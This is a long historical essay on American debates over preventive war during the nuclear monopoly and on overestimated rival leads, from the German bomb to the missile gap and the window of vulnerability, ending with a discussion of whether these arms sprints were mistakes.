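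In December 1947 a board evaluating the atomic tests at Bikini, chaired by Karl Compton, the president of MIT, recommended that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could do it significant damage. When the proposal went to President Truman, the Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed those paragraphs so that he would notice them. In his covering letter, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal described the necessary legislation, which would redefine aggression and make it the President's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. The board's wording covered strikes both on bombers about to take off and on bombers that might exist in ten years. Gentile thinks that uncertainty about what would count as a sufficient threat, together with the American ideal of never throwing the first punch, kept preventive war from becoming policy.

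### The public argument of 1950

By August 1950 the monopoly was over and the United States was fighting in Korea. Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, told an audience in Boston that Americans should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation". Anderson, by then commandant of the Air War College, told a reporter that, if ordered, he could break up Russia's five "A-bomb nests" in a week. The Air Force chief of staff relieved him of his post.

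Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out both sides. The argument for war was that America's effective superiority would never be greater. The United States might always have more bombs, but the surplus would not help once the Soviet Union had a couple of hundred, enough to wreck American industry. The argument against was that Anderson could bomb factories but not the bombs the Soviets had already hidden, which the magazine guessed numbered between 10 and 60. Meanwhile, the Red Army would overrun Western Europe, which was worth more than everything the United States could destroy in Russia.

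The guess about hidden bombs was probably too high. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for its third bomb until 28 December 1949. The risk of retaliation was a weaker objection in 1950 than *Time*'s readers had reason to think, but the objection about Europe was as strong as it appeared.

Historians were slow to see how many people had taken the idea seriously. Marc Trachtenberg found it in the Air Force, Congress and the press in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), and Russell Buhite and William Christopher Hamel followed the same discussion up to 1955 in *War for Peace* (1990). Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, credit Trachtenberg with showing that the impulse was much stronger than many scholars had realised. Betts notes that the research changed Trachtenberg's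 mind. Ordinary Americans held the view too. *What Are We Waiting For?* draws on a file of letters Matthews received in support of his speech, and attributes much of the support to a belief that atomic bombs were silver bullets.

None of this shows that the United States came close to starting a war. A general's lecture and a senator's remark are evidence only of what people would say aloud. Truman opposed preventive war, writing in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Jervis also doubts that leaders are as consistent as Trachtenberg's method requires, since they often improvise under pressure.

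### A monopoly with nothing behind it

The public did not know how few bombs the United States had. The figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*.

| Year | American bombs | Total yield in megatons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
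| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |

Even these numbers overstate the usable arsenal in the early years. In April 1947 the stockpile probably held the parts for seven bombs, none of them assembled, while military planners thought they needed about four hundred. For a time engineers feared that they would have to shut down part of the Hanford works, which produced the plutonium. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), someone who was in the room when Truman learned of the situation that year remembered that he "looked grim and gray".

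Because the size of the arsenal was secret, hardly anyone else could have pointed out the main weakness in the advocates' argument for using it. Even Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law governing atomic energy, complained in a 1949 speech that he did not know whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces the speech.

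The war plans relied on the bombs anyway. Pincher, in 1946, called for an immediate atomic air offensive from bases in Britain, Egypt and India, followed by an invasion if the bombing did not end the war. Broiler, approved in November 1947, kept the offensive but allowed for smaller forces. Crankshaft, in 1948, briefly discussed attacking the population to break its will, but the planners dropped the idea because they did not understand how the attacks would have that effect. The United States had fifty bombs in 1948, while TROJAN, the plan for fiscal year 1949, listed seventy urban areas as targets. Strategic Air Command expected to attack them in about thirty days.

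In May 1949 a committee of officers from all three services estimated the effects of TROJAN's opening offensive. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues) predicted a temporary loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. Of the 28 million people in the seventy cities, as many as 2.7 million would die and another 4 million would be injured. The committee concluded that the Soviet government would not surrender, and that most Soviet citizens would decide their government's propaganda had been right and fight harder. The Soviet army could still advance rapidly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and would slow down only later, as fuel and spare equipment ran out.

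This was the optimistic case, because the committee was told to assume that every bomb reached its target and to leave the bombers' chances of getting there to a separate study. For comparison, the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the war against Germany without giving in.

Harmon's committee called the bomb the only means of inflicting serious damage quickly and recommended preparing to deliver as many as possible, but it expected atomic bombing to be the start of a long war. The Joint Chiefs wrote that assumption into their next plan, Offtackle, which they approved in December 1949, four months after the American nuclear monopoly ended. Under the plan, as Holloway describes it, the Allies would lose most of Western Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and then fight their way back onto the continent much as they had in 1944.

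The Americans were ahead, and the advocates were right that the lead would soon end. Their argument fails because they had no way to convert the lead into victory with tolerable losses. In the two-period bargaining model, a side with only an even chance of winning does better to accept a generous peace, however far its odds are going to fall.

The United States also had its nuclear monopoly before it had the means to use it. In 1947, when no rival had a bomb, it could hardly have damaged the Soviet Union. By 1954 it had 1,703 bombs, but the Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for five years. If there was ever a time when a first strike might have crippled the Soviet state without much retaliation, it was the early 1950s, after the deadline set by the closing-window argument had passed.

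### What the monopoly could not buy

Even a weapon too weak to win a war might frighten a rival into concessions. Russell was counting on this, and Truman and his Secretary of War had hoped in 1945 to trade atomic information for Soviet concessions. Stalin anticipated the pressure and told his colleagues to show "tenacity and steadfastness". At the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945, the Soviet delegation was more stubborn than the Americans had expected. Holloway concludes that the bomb made Stalin more careful about war but less willing to compromise, because compromise would have looked like weakness.

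Truman never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly. In July 1948, during Stalin's blockade of West Berlin, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted another ten months. The deployment may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the airlift planes, though he had other reasons not to start a war.

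### Rejection under Truman and Eisenhower

On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered a review of strategy in light of the Soviet bomb. Paul Nitze of the State Department led the drafting of the report from February to April, according to *NSC-68*, a chapter in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. The report, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, considers four courses of action, one of which is war.

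Nitze's team took the case for war seriously, calling it "a powerful argument in the light of history" that free countries might never mobilise properly except in wartime. But an American offensive could consist only of atomic bombing, which they did not believe would make the Kremlin capitulate. The Soviet Union could still occupy most of Europe and Asia, and the war to dislodge it would destroy much of what the Americans were trying to protect. They added that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and even more Europeans, making it hard to build a decent order afterwards. They therefore ruled out any attack except a counter-attack against a blow already on its way or about to fall. This allowed pre-emption, and they said openly that it would be best to strike before the Soviet blow landed.

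The same paper admits that the United States was not prepared to use its atomic superiority to coerce the Soviet Union into an agreement. The country had a real lead but had decided not to use it in either of the ways the advocates proposed.

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, returned to the question because he worried about the cost of the arms race. He wrote to his Secretary of State that September that if the race went on forever, its cost might drive the country to war or dictatorship. Americans might then have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested considering a deliberately provoked war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious menace. The Army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, called the suggestion contrary to American principles, and by the end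 of the year Eisenhower had approved a policy statement that rejected preventive war. Trachtenberg found both Eisenhower's message and the study group's document.

Eisenhower's press secretary recorded one of his reasons for rejecting such proposals. In June 1954 Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do with victory if it left them a ruined territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok without a government. The war plans of 1949 had raised doubts about whether the United States could win. By 1954 it had a much better chance of destroying the Soviet Union, but Eisenhower could not see what lasting good that would do.

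### What the urgency did justify

Fear of losing the lead still changed American policy a good deal. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American offer at the United Nations to put atomic energy under international control. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of the work, from uranium mines to reactors. It could inspect any country, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only in stages, after the controls were working.

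The offer was generous for a country with a monopoly. It was also an attempt to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because it would have frozen the Soviet programme while the Americans knew how to build a bomb and the Soviets did not. If the arrangement had broken down halfway, the United States could have resumed production within months, while the Soviets would have been years behind. The military-history site Weapons and Warfare explains Moscow's distrust in much the same way. The Soviets proposed the reverse order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first and inspection later, which would have ended the American lead in return for a promise. The UN commission voted for the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never put into effect. Stalin had ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, so he may have been unwilling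 to stop on any terms.

The United States also tried to extend its lead through secrecy, even from its partners. McMahon's Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain and Canada off from the project they had helped to create. Fleming's *The Cold War & Its Origins, 1917–1960* describes a secret meeting at Blair House on 14 July 1949, at which Truman discussed their request for a larger share with leading members of Congress. Several of those members soon attacked the idea in public. The policy did little to slow the Soviet Union, which had been reading stolen American documents for years and tested its first bomb six weeks after the meeting. It did delay Britain, which had to repeat much of the work and first tested a bomb in October 1952.

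#### The build-up and the year 1954

Nitze's team recommended rearmament instead of war. They argued that American atomic superiority was still deterring the Soviet Union, which gave the West time to build up its other forces. They thought that if existing programmes continued unchanged, the Soviet Union might be able to create a disastrous situation by 1954, when it would have enough bombs for a devastating surprise attack. Rearmament was meant to postpone that date. This is a closing-window argument in which the leader uses the time to strengthen itself rather than to attack its rival.

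NSC 68 looked unaffordable when Truman received it in April 1950. The United States was spending about 6 per cent of its national product on its armed forces, and NSC 68 said that in an emergency the country could devote half to defence, foreign aid and investment together. North Korea invaded the South in June. In December, after China had entered the war, the government moved the target for completing the build-up from 1954 to 1952. By 1953 the defence budget was about three times as large as in 1950.

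The warning about 1954 was conditional on programmes that Truman then replaced, so it cannot be scored as a plain forecast. The Soviet Union did not attack in 1954. Most of its long-range bombers at the time could have reached the United States only on one-way flights, so the warning probably overstated the Soviet ability to deliver bombs, even if it was right about the bombs themselves. Still, rearmament depended less on getting the date right than any other measure defended with the closing-window argument, because a stronger army in Europe was useful whether the danger came in 1952, in 1960 or never.

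NSC 68 also discouraged diplomacy. It said that any attempt to negotiate a general settlement during the build-up "could be only a tactic", since the terms would reflect the West's weakness at the time. That reasoning can postpone talks indefinitely, because a government that fears it is falling behind will always prefer to negotiate later.

#### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test also settled an argument about a much larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to ignite a second, far more powerful reaction. American scientists had been studying the idea since the war without finding a design that worked. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, traces the decision from the meeting of the commission's scientific advisers on 28 to 30 October 1949 to Truman's order on 31 January 1950. The advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed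 a crash programme. They thought the existing kind of bomb was enough to answer a Soviet attack and that the new one would be a weapon for killing whole populations. An alliance of officers and members of Congress pressed for the programme, arguing that the Soviet Union might build a hydrogen bomb first.

The advocates were right that a Soviet hydrogen bomb was coming. Soviet physicists, including Andrei Sakharov, had been working on one since 1948, before Truman made his decision. The United States exploded its first full-scale device on 1 November 1952, with a yield of 10 megatons. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type in August 1953 and a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

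That makes the new lead either nine months or, by the stricter comparison, three years, which is about a year shorter than the fission lead. The nine-month figure is also defensible, because the Soviet weapon of 1953 was small enough for an aircraft to carry, whereas the American device of 1952 was the size of a small building. The Americans avoided being second, which was worth something to them, but they gained no lasting advantage. Both countries now faced weapons hundreds of times more powerful than those of 1945. An agreement by both sides not to test, as two members of Oppenheimer's committee suggested, might have prevented this. Since nobody proposed it to Stalin, it is impossible to know whether he would have accepted or kept it.

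### China, 1963 and 1964

Fifteen years after the first Soviet test, the United States again had to decide whether to stop a hostile communist state from getting the bomb. This time the circumstances favoured a strike much more. China had no nuclear weapons to use in retaliation against the tens of thousands held by the United States. China also had few main facilities, and American satellites could photograph them. The forecasts were more accurate too. In December 1960, American intelligence agencies thought China would most probably test a bomb in 1963, and possibly as late as 1964. The test took place on 16 October 1964.

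John F. Kennedy said at a press conference in August 1963 that a nuclear-armed China could create a more dangerous situation than any since the Second World War. A few weeks earlier he had told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000–01), by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, reconstructs the debate over such action from declassified papers. Officials considered air attacks, sabotage by agents and parachute raids by troops from Taiwan.

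Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against all of them. He expected a Chinese bomb to have little effect on the military balance, since China would still be hopelessly outmatched and would know it. He also argued that an unprovoked attack would do the United States great political harm and would at best delay the programme for a few years. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let the test happen than strike without provocation. They left open the possibility of acting with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador showed no more interest than Khrushchev had.

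In hindsight, the decision not to attack looks better than its makers could have known. The uranium for the bomb came from a plant at Lanzhou, so attacking only the Baotou reactor, where analysts had been looking, would have killed people and enraged China without delaying the test. A government that wants to stop a rival from catching up needs to know how the rival will do it, and a forecaster can get that wrong even when the predicted date is nearly right.

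Robert Johnson was also right about the consequences of a Chinese bomb. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, but its nuclear forces remained far weaker than those of the United States for decades. It did not use its weapons or conquer its neighbours with them. In 1972 President Nixon visited Beijing to seek China's help against the Soviet Union.

### Did parity bring nuclear war?

The gravest prediction made during the American nuclear monopoly was that two nuclear powers would eventually fight. The Soviet Union had the atomic bomb in 1949, the hydrogen bomb in 1955 and roughly as many long-range missiles as the United States by about 1970. It dissolved in 1991 without fighting a nuclear war.

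Smaller predictions did no better, although one, that the bomb would make Stalin bolder, is arguable. North Korea invaded South Korea ten months after the Soviet test. But Stalin was still refusing to approve an attack in September 1949, after the test, and he changed his mind in January 1950. Holloway thinks the communist victory in China influenced that decision more than the bomb did, since Stalin had almost no bombs yet.

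Mutual fear of nuclear war plausibly explains the peace. By the mid-1950s the American, British and Soviet leaders had all seen reports of the hydrogen bomb tests and been frightened by them. At Geneva in July 1955, Eisenhower made a point of telling the Soviets that fallout from a major war could destroy the northern hemisphere. Khrushchev went home encouraged, having realised that "our enemies probably feared us as much as we feared them". Each side knew that a nuclear war would be unacceptable, and knew that the other side knew it. People who argued for war in 1948 had assumed that a stronger Soviet Union would be more aggressive, and had given little thought to how much more it would have to lose.

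The absence of nuclear war may instead have been luck. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the exhausted captain wanted to fire it, and Vasily Arkhipov, another officer on board, talked him out of it. Kennedy later put the chance of war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If he was right, the absence of war is weak evidence that deterrence was safe.

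The absence of nuclear war between 1949 and 2026 is strong evidence against the view that war was close to certain within a generation. If the chance of war had been one in two each decade, the chance of avoiding it for that long would have been about 1 in 200. But the record is consistent with a risk of 1 per cent a year, which would have given the world a 46 per cent chance of avoiding war over the same period. That risk would still make war more likely than not over a century. The record also cannot disprove a prediction of war "sooner or later", because such a prediction has no date.

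Some people also object that survivors will always find that they survived, whatever the odds were. This objection is strongest for a war that would have left no survivors, and weaker for the 1950s, when arsenals were smaller and many people would have survived a nuclear war.

If luck played a large part, the case for preventive war was stronger than the outcome alone suggests. As an illustration, if a war in 1948 would have killed 10 million people and one in the 1960s 300 million, the early war would have meant fewer expected deaths as long as the later one had more than a 1 in 30 chance of happening. Many people would refuse to kill 10 million on such a calculation, which also assumes that the early war would have removed the danger for good. With thirteen bombs in 1947 or fifty in 1948, the United States had no obvious way of making the Soviet Union surrender, let alone of policing so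 large a country to prevent a second attempt to build the bomb. It would also have had to prevent or accept the bombs that Britain, France and China later built.

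## Fears that a rival was ahead, 1939 to 1983

The people who proposed to attack or threaten the Soviet Union thought the United States was ahead, but some of the largest American weapons programmes grew out of the fear that a rival was ahead or soon would be. This fear reverses the closing-window argument. In the reversed argument, the rival is about to gain a lead that will open a window of vulnerability, and only a crash programme can close it in time. Americans reasoned this way about a German atomic bomb, Soviet bombers and missiles, and the safety of their own missile silos, and each time they overestimated the rival.

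### The German bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret, feared that German physicists would now see how to make a bomb. In August 1939 he persuaded Einstein to sign a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might be used to build extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, Allied scientists had good reasons to think Germany was ahead, including the discovery of fission and the evidence about German heavy water.

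Germany started a uranium project in 1939 but decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, who study catastrophic risks, give two reasons in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the project's physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the materials and workers for other weapons.

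The physicists' own aims are less clear. Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, describes a long dispute over whether Heisenberg and his colleagues were trying to build a bomb or to obstruct one, and whether they understood how it would work. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) credited them with quietly agreeing to play down the possibility of a bomb so that they would not have to give Hitler one. Bernstein and Cassidy (1995), in *Bomb Apologetics*, think the physicists made up a story of this kind after the war. The British were holding ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house, when news of Hiroshima came. The news astounded them because they had believed they were far ahead of the Allies. Physicists on both sides had thought Germany was ahead, although it had put little effort into building a bomb.

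According to the Federation of American Scientists, British scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but they made little effort to tell the Americans, who did not accept what they were told. Firmer evidence came in November 1944, when Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the armies across Europe, found a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. The papers showed that Germany had not yet achieved a chain reaction, which the Americans had managed almost two years earlier.

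Nearly the whole American effort came after Germany had decided against building a bomb. Groves took charge of the project in September 1942, three months after that decision, and the project spent almost all of its roughly $2 billion under him.

### Why the project went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. The size of the American effort made him doubt that Germany could match it, but he says in Underwood (2009), *Joseph Rotblat*, that he stayed because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on a bomb long before, he resigned and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason.

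Others had the same motive for joining and did not leave. In *Rotblat Account*, written forty years later, he lists the reasons they gave him. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. The head of security at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his colleagues could not debate them with him. CERN Courier calls it remarkable how few people at the laboratory questioned going on, even though the fear of a German bomb was fading and many already worried about a postwar arms race.

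If Rotblat's memory is right, Groves had never shared the scientists' motive. Rotblat recalled hearing him say at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though Rotblat did not vouch for the exact words.

In July 1945, Szilard circulated a petition to President Truman, which 69 colleagues also signed. The signers reminded Truman that they had feared a German atomic attack and that Germany's defeat had removed the danger. They asked him not to use the bomb against Japan unless Japan had refused to surrender after the terms were made public, but they did not ask him to stop making bombs. They also warned that an arms race would leave American cities in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation". The petition did not reach Truman before the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

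By the time the Alsos mission reached Strasbourg, stopping the Manhattan Project would have saved little, because the factories existed, most of the money had been spent, and the first test was eight months away. A crash programme started out of fear can still look cheap to finish two years later, even if it has become hard to defend on the original grounds.

### Did the fear bring the bomb forward by a decade?

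Belfield argues that the nuclear scientists' main effect was to hasten nuclear weapons, perhaps by a decade. He thinks the United States would not have made such an effort without their advocacy, and would have found the expense hard to justify after the war.

The letter to Roosevelt had less effect than its fame suggests, leading to a committee that began with $6,000. Work sped up in 1941, after a British group, the Maud Committee, concluded that a bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943. Its members also feared Germany, but they thought the work worth doing even if the war ended first, since no country would want to be without such a weapon when others might have it. Physicists in France, the Soviet Union and Japan had also seen that a bomb might be possible. Because fission was public knowledge from early 1939, somebody would probably have built a bomb eventually even without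 the fear of Germany, which mainly affected the timing.

The delay depends on when a programme would otherwise have begun and how fast it would have gone. If the United States had waited until 1946 and then kept to its wartime pace of just under four years, it would have had a bomb in about 1950, five years later than it did. Britain, with the benefit of wartime experience, took almost six years from its decision in January 1947. At that pace, the United States would have had a bomb in 1952. China took nearly ten years from its decision in 1955, a pace at which the United States would have had a bomb in 1956. An estimate of five to seven years is therefore easier to defend than one of a decade, which requires either a slow programme or a late start.

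But a late start is quite possible. Congress would have had to fund an unproven weapon in peacetime, and Stalin began his own crash programme only after Hiroshima. Belfield also points to Soviet spying on the Americans, but if Burr is right that the spying saved the Soviets a year or two, it explains only a small part of a decade.

Much of that delay also depends on removing the fear in 1939, when Germany did have a project and had not yet decided to limit it. The fear became mistaken only in June 1942, when Germany made that decision. If the Americans had learned of it at once, they might have slowed down, but they already knew that a bomb was probably feasible, and they were still at war with Japan.

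### The bomber gap and the missile gap

From 1954 to 1957, American national intelligence estimates forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers. In 1956 the Soviet Union had about 30 M-4s, the jet bomber that worried the Americans most, and it built only about a hundred in all. The United States, meanwhile, built more than 2,500 B-47 and B-52 jet bombers.

The fear then moved to missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the world's first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Five weeks after Sputnik, a panel of outside experts set up to study fallout shelters gave Eisenhower a much broader warning. More than ninety people had worked on the Security Resources Panel's *Report to the President* (1957), usually called the Gaither Report after the panel's first chairman, Rowan Gaither.

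The panel thought the danger might become critical in 1959 or early 1960, because by then Soviet missiles might be able to destroy Strategic Air Command's bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate. "The next two years seem to us critical," it wrote. It recommended raising the planned first force of ICBMs from 80 to 600, and that of shorter-range missiles from 60 to 240. Measures to protect and strengthen the deterrent would cost $19 billion over five years, and shelters and other civil defences another $25 billion. The annual defence budget was then $38 billion.

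Two details of the report show how one such argument leads to another. The panel had noticed that the Soviet Union was building few long-range bombers, and it concluded that the Soviets were probably shifting their effort to missiles, rather than that earlier fears had been exaggerated. It also saw a window of opportunity alongside the window of vulnerability. It argued that once American bombers were on alert, the United States should consider negotiating, because its position might never be so strong again.

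Eisenhower rejected the shelter programme and most of the extra spending, though he sped up some missile work. Intelligence agencies spent the next four years trying to count Soviet ICBMs. Most of the figures below come from a CIA history of that attempt, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. All the figures are for missiles on launchers.

| Estimate | For mid-1961 | For mid-1963 |
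|---|---|---|
| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961, most agencies | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| September 1961, most agencies | 10–25 (that month) | 75–125 |
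| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| **Later count** | **4** | **91** |

The CIA's August 1960 forecast of the Soviet missile force for the following summer was nearly forty times too high, and even the Army and Navy's was twelve times too high. In June 1961 most agencies still put the current force at 50 or more. The forecasts for 1963 were closer because the Soviet Union did eventually build a missile force, though later than expected and with a different missile.

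The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Bird and Bird think each service's budget interests influenced its estimates. But the Army and Navy stood to gain from low estimates, and theirs were still too high in 1960, so service rivalry cannot be the whole explanation.

Because the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, analysts also reasonably but wrongly expected it to deploy the missile widely. The SS-6 flew well, but it was enormous, needed huge support facilities, and could not hold its fuel for long. In about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile. Khrushchev hid this decision by boasting in February 1959 that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted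 his claim as fact.

Some evidence went against the agencies' forecasts. By the autumn of 1960 they had evaluated about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated that a programme of the forecast size might need as many as 500,000 construction workers. More launch sites could have been in the large areas that American U-2 spy planes had not photographed, but nobody could explain how so many workers had left no trace.

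Showing that the missiles did not exist meant looking almost everywhere they could be. The U-2 was poorly suited to this, and Eisenhower had stopped its flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy because he feared the diplomatic consequences. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot one down on its way to photograph Plesetsk, where they were building their first operational launch site. In August the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The following spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

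By September 1961, U.S. intelligence agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where Soviet ICBMs were most likely to be. They cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the later count fell within that range.

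The declassified text of this estimate gives 10 to 25 missiles, although writers often attribute a figure of four to it. Belfield and Ruhl do so in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, following Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst who had worked on the problem. The figure of four comes from later analysis of the whole Soviet programme. The United States, with about forty ICBMs, was ahead on either figure. The danger was more serious in Europe, because the same estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of America's allies.

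#### What the United States built meanwhile

Sputnik and the Soviet ICBM led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024) reports that ten years after Sputnik the country had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs in silos and 656 missiles on 41 submarines. Most of these missiles went into service after reconnaissance satellites had disproved the missile gap.

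Belfield thinks the gap brought the American missile build-up forward by about five years. That may be true of how many missiles were built, but the gap cannot have brought forward the development of the ICBM, which was already under way. Von Hippel recounts that the Air Force began its urgent ICBM programme in August 1954 and aimed to have a working system within six years, so the United States would have had ICBMs by about 1960 even without Sputnik or the Gaither Report.

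Ellsberg argued that the Soviet Union was not preparing for world conquest, because it could have built hundreds of missiles by 1961 and had not tried. That conclusion is too strong, because the SS-6 was a poor weapon to build in hundreds, and in September 1961 US intelligence agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. By 1983 the Soviet Union had nearly 1,400.

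### The window of vulnerability

The Soviet missiles of the 1970s did exist in large numbers, so the debate shifted to their accuracy. An American silo could survive a nuclear explosion unless the explosion was very close. If Soviet warheads could land within about 1,000 feet of the silos, a first strike might destroy most of the American ICBMs and leave the Soviet Union with missiles in reserve. People called this danger the "window of vulnerability".

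The Committee on the Present Danger, founded in 1976 by advocates of a stronger nuclear force, thought the CIA was underrating the accuracy of Soviet missiles. President Gerald Ford's intelligence advisers supported an outside review, and the CIA agreed to let a group called Team B check its work. Von Hippel says that Team B leaned towards the worst case and that later CIA estimates followed it. The Pentagon planned to protect 200 new MX missiles by shuttling them among some 5,000 shelters on 8,000 miles of special road, so that the Soviets would not know which shelters to attack. The plan failed because Nevada and Utah opposed it.

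President Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned on the danger, asked a commission led by the retired general Brent Scowcroft to find another way to base the missiles. The commission reported in April 1983. *Notes and Comment* (1983), in *The New Yorker*, remarked that the commission had been formed to solve the problem of the window and had simply erased it.

In the *Report of the President's Commission on Strategic Forces* (1983), Scowcroft and his colleagues said that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos with only part of its ICBM force. They did not think this made the country as a whole vulnerable or an attack attractive, because Soviet planners would also have to deal with American bombers and submarines. The submarines alone carried about 5,000 warheads and were quieter than their Soviet counterparts.

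The Scowcroft Commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles into old silos and developing a small missile with a single warhead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1983). It recommended the old silos even though it believed the Soviets could destroy silos of that kind. The United States eventually deployed 50 MX missiles.

Even the commission's judgement about the silos was probably too pessimistic. Papers kept by Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet official, indicate that Soviet ICBMs had not reached the necessary accuracy by the time the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The accuracy of American missiles improved faster. The MX and a new submarine missile, the Trident II, posed the threat to Soviet silos that Americans had feared for their own, and the Soviet Union moved many of its missiles onto mobile launchers.

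### Were these sprints mistakes?

Belfield calls the Manhattan Project and the missile build-up mistaken sprints. In both cases, he argues, the participants thought they were racing a totalitarian enemy that was not racing, and the main result was to hasten dangerous weapons. He drew the comparison in 2022 to warn people who might back a sprint towards advanced AI, and advised them to make sure first that a rival was sprinting too.

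Ruhl objected that this relies on hindsight. Nobody in 1939 could rule out a Nazi bomb, and a Nazi monopoly would have been terrible. He argued that people facing such uncertainty should weigh the possible outcomes and not default to scepticism about the threat. He also pointed out that some races were real, such as the one for the hydrogen bomb.

A sprint can be worth its cost even when the fear behind it is probably false. Let $q$ be the chance that the rival is sprinting, $L$ the loss from failing to respond if it is, and $C$ the cost of a sprint that would prevent that loss. Sprinting makes sense when $qL > C$. If $L$ is 100, $C$ is 10 and $q$ is 0.3, the fear will be false seven times out of ten, but sprinting still gains 20 on average after its cost. Finding out beforehand what the rival was doing would avoid the cost in those seven cases, and so would be worth up to 7, or 70% of the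 cost of a sprint.

Ruhl's objection therefore holds even if most such fears are false, and the sprint could have been justified without undermining Belfield's advice about intelligence. They disagree about $C$. If bringing nuclear weapons forward by several years did great harm, $C$ might be 40 rather than 10, and the same fear would no longer justify the sprint.

Belfield and Ruhl later came close to agreeing. Belfield accepted that the decisions of 1939 to 1942 and of about 1957 to 1959 were defensible at the time, but said it was more telling that the programmes continued after the discoveries of 1944 and 1961. He and Ruhl wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the American scientists were "surely right" in 1942 and that a sprint can be based on a mistake without being a bad choice.

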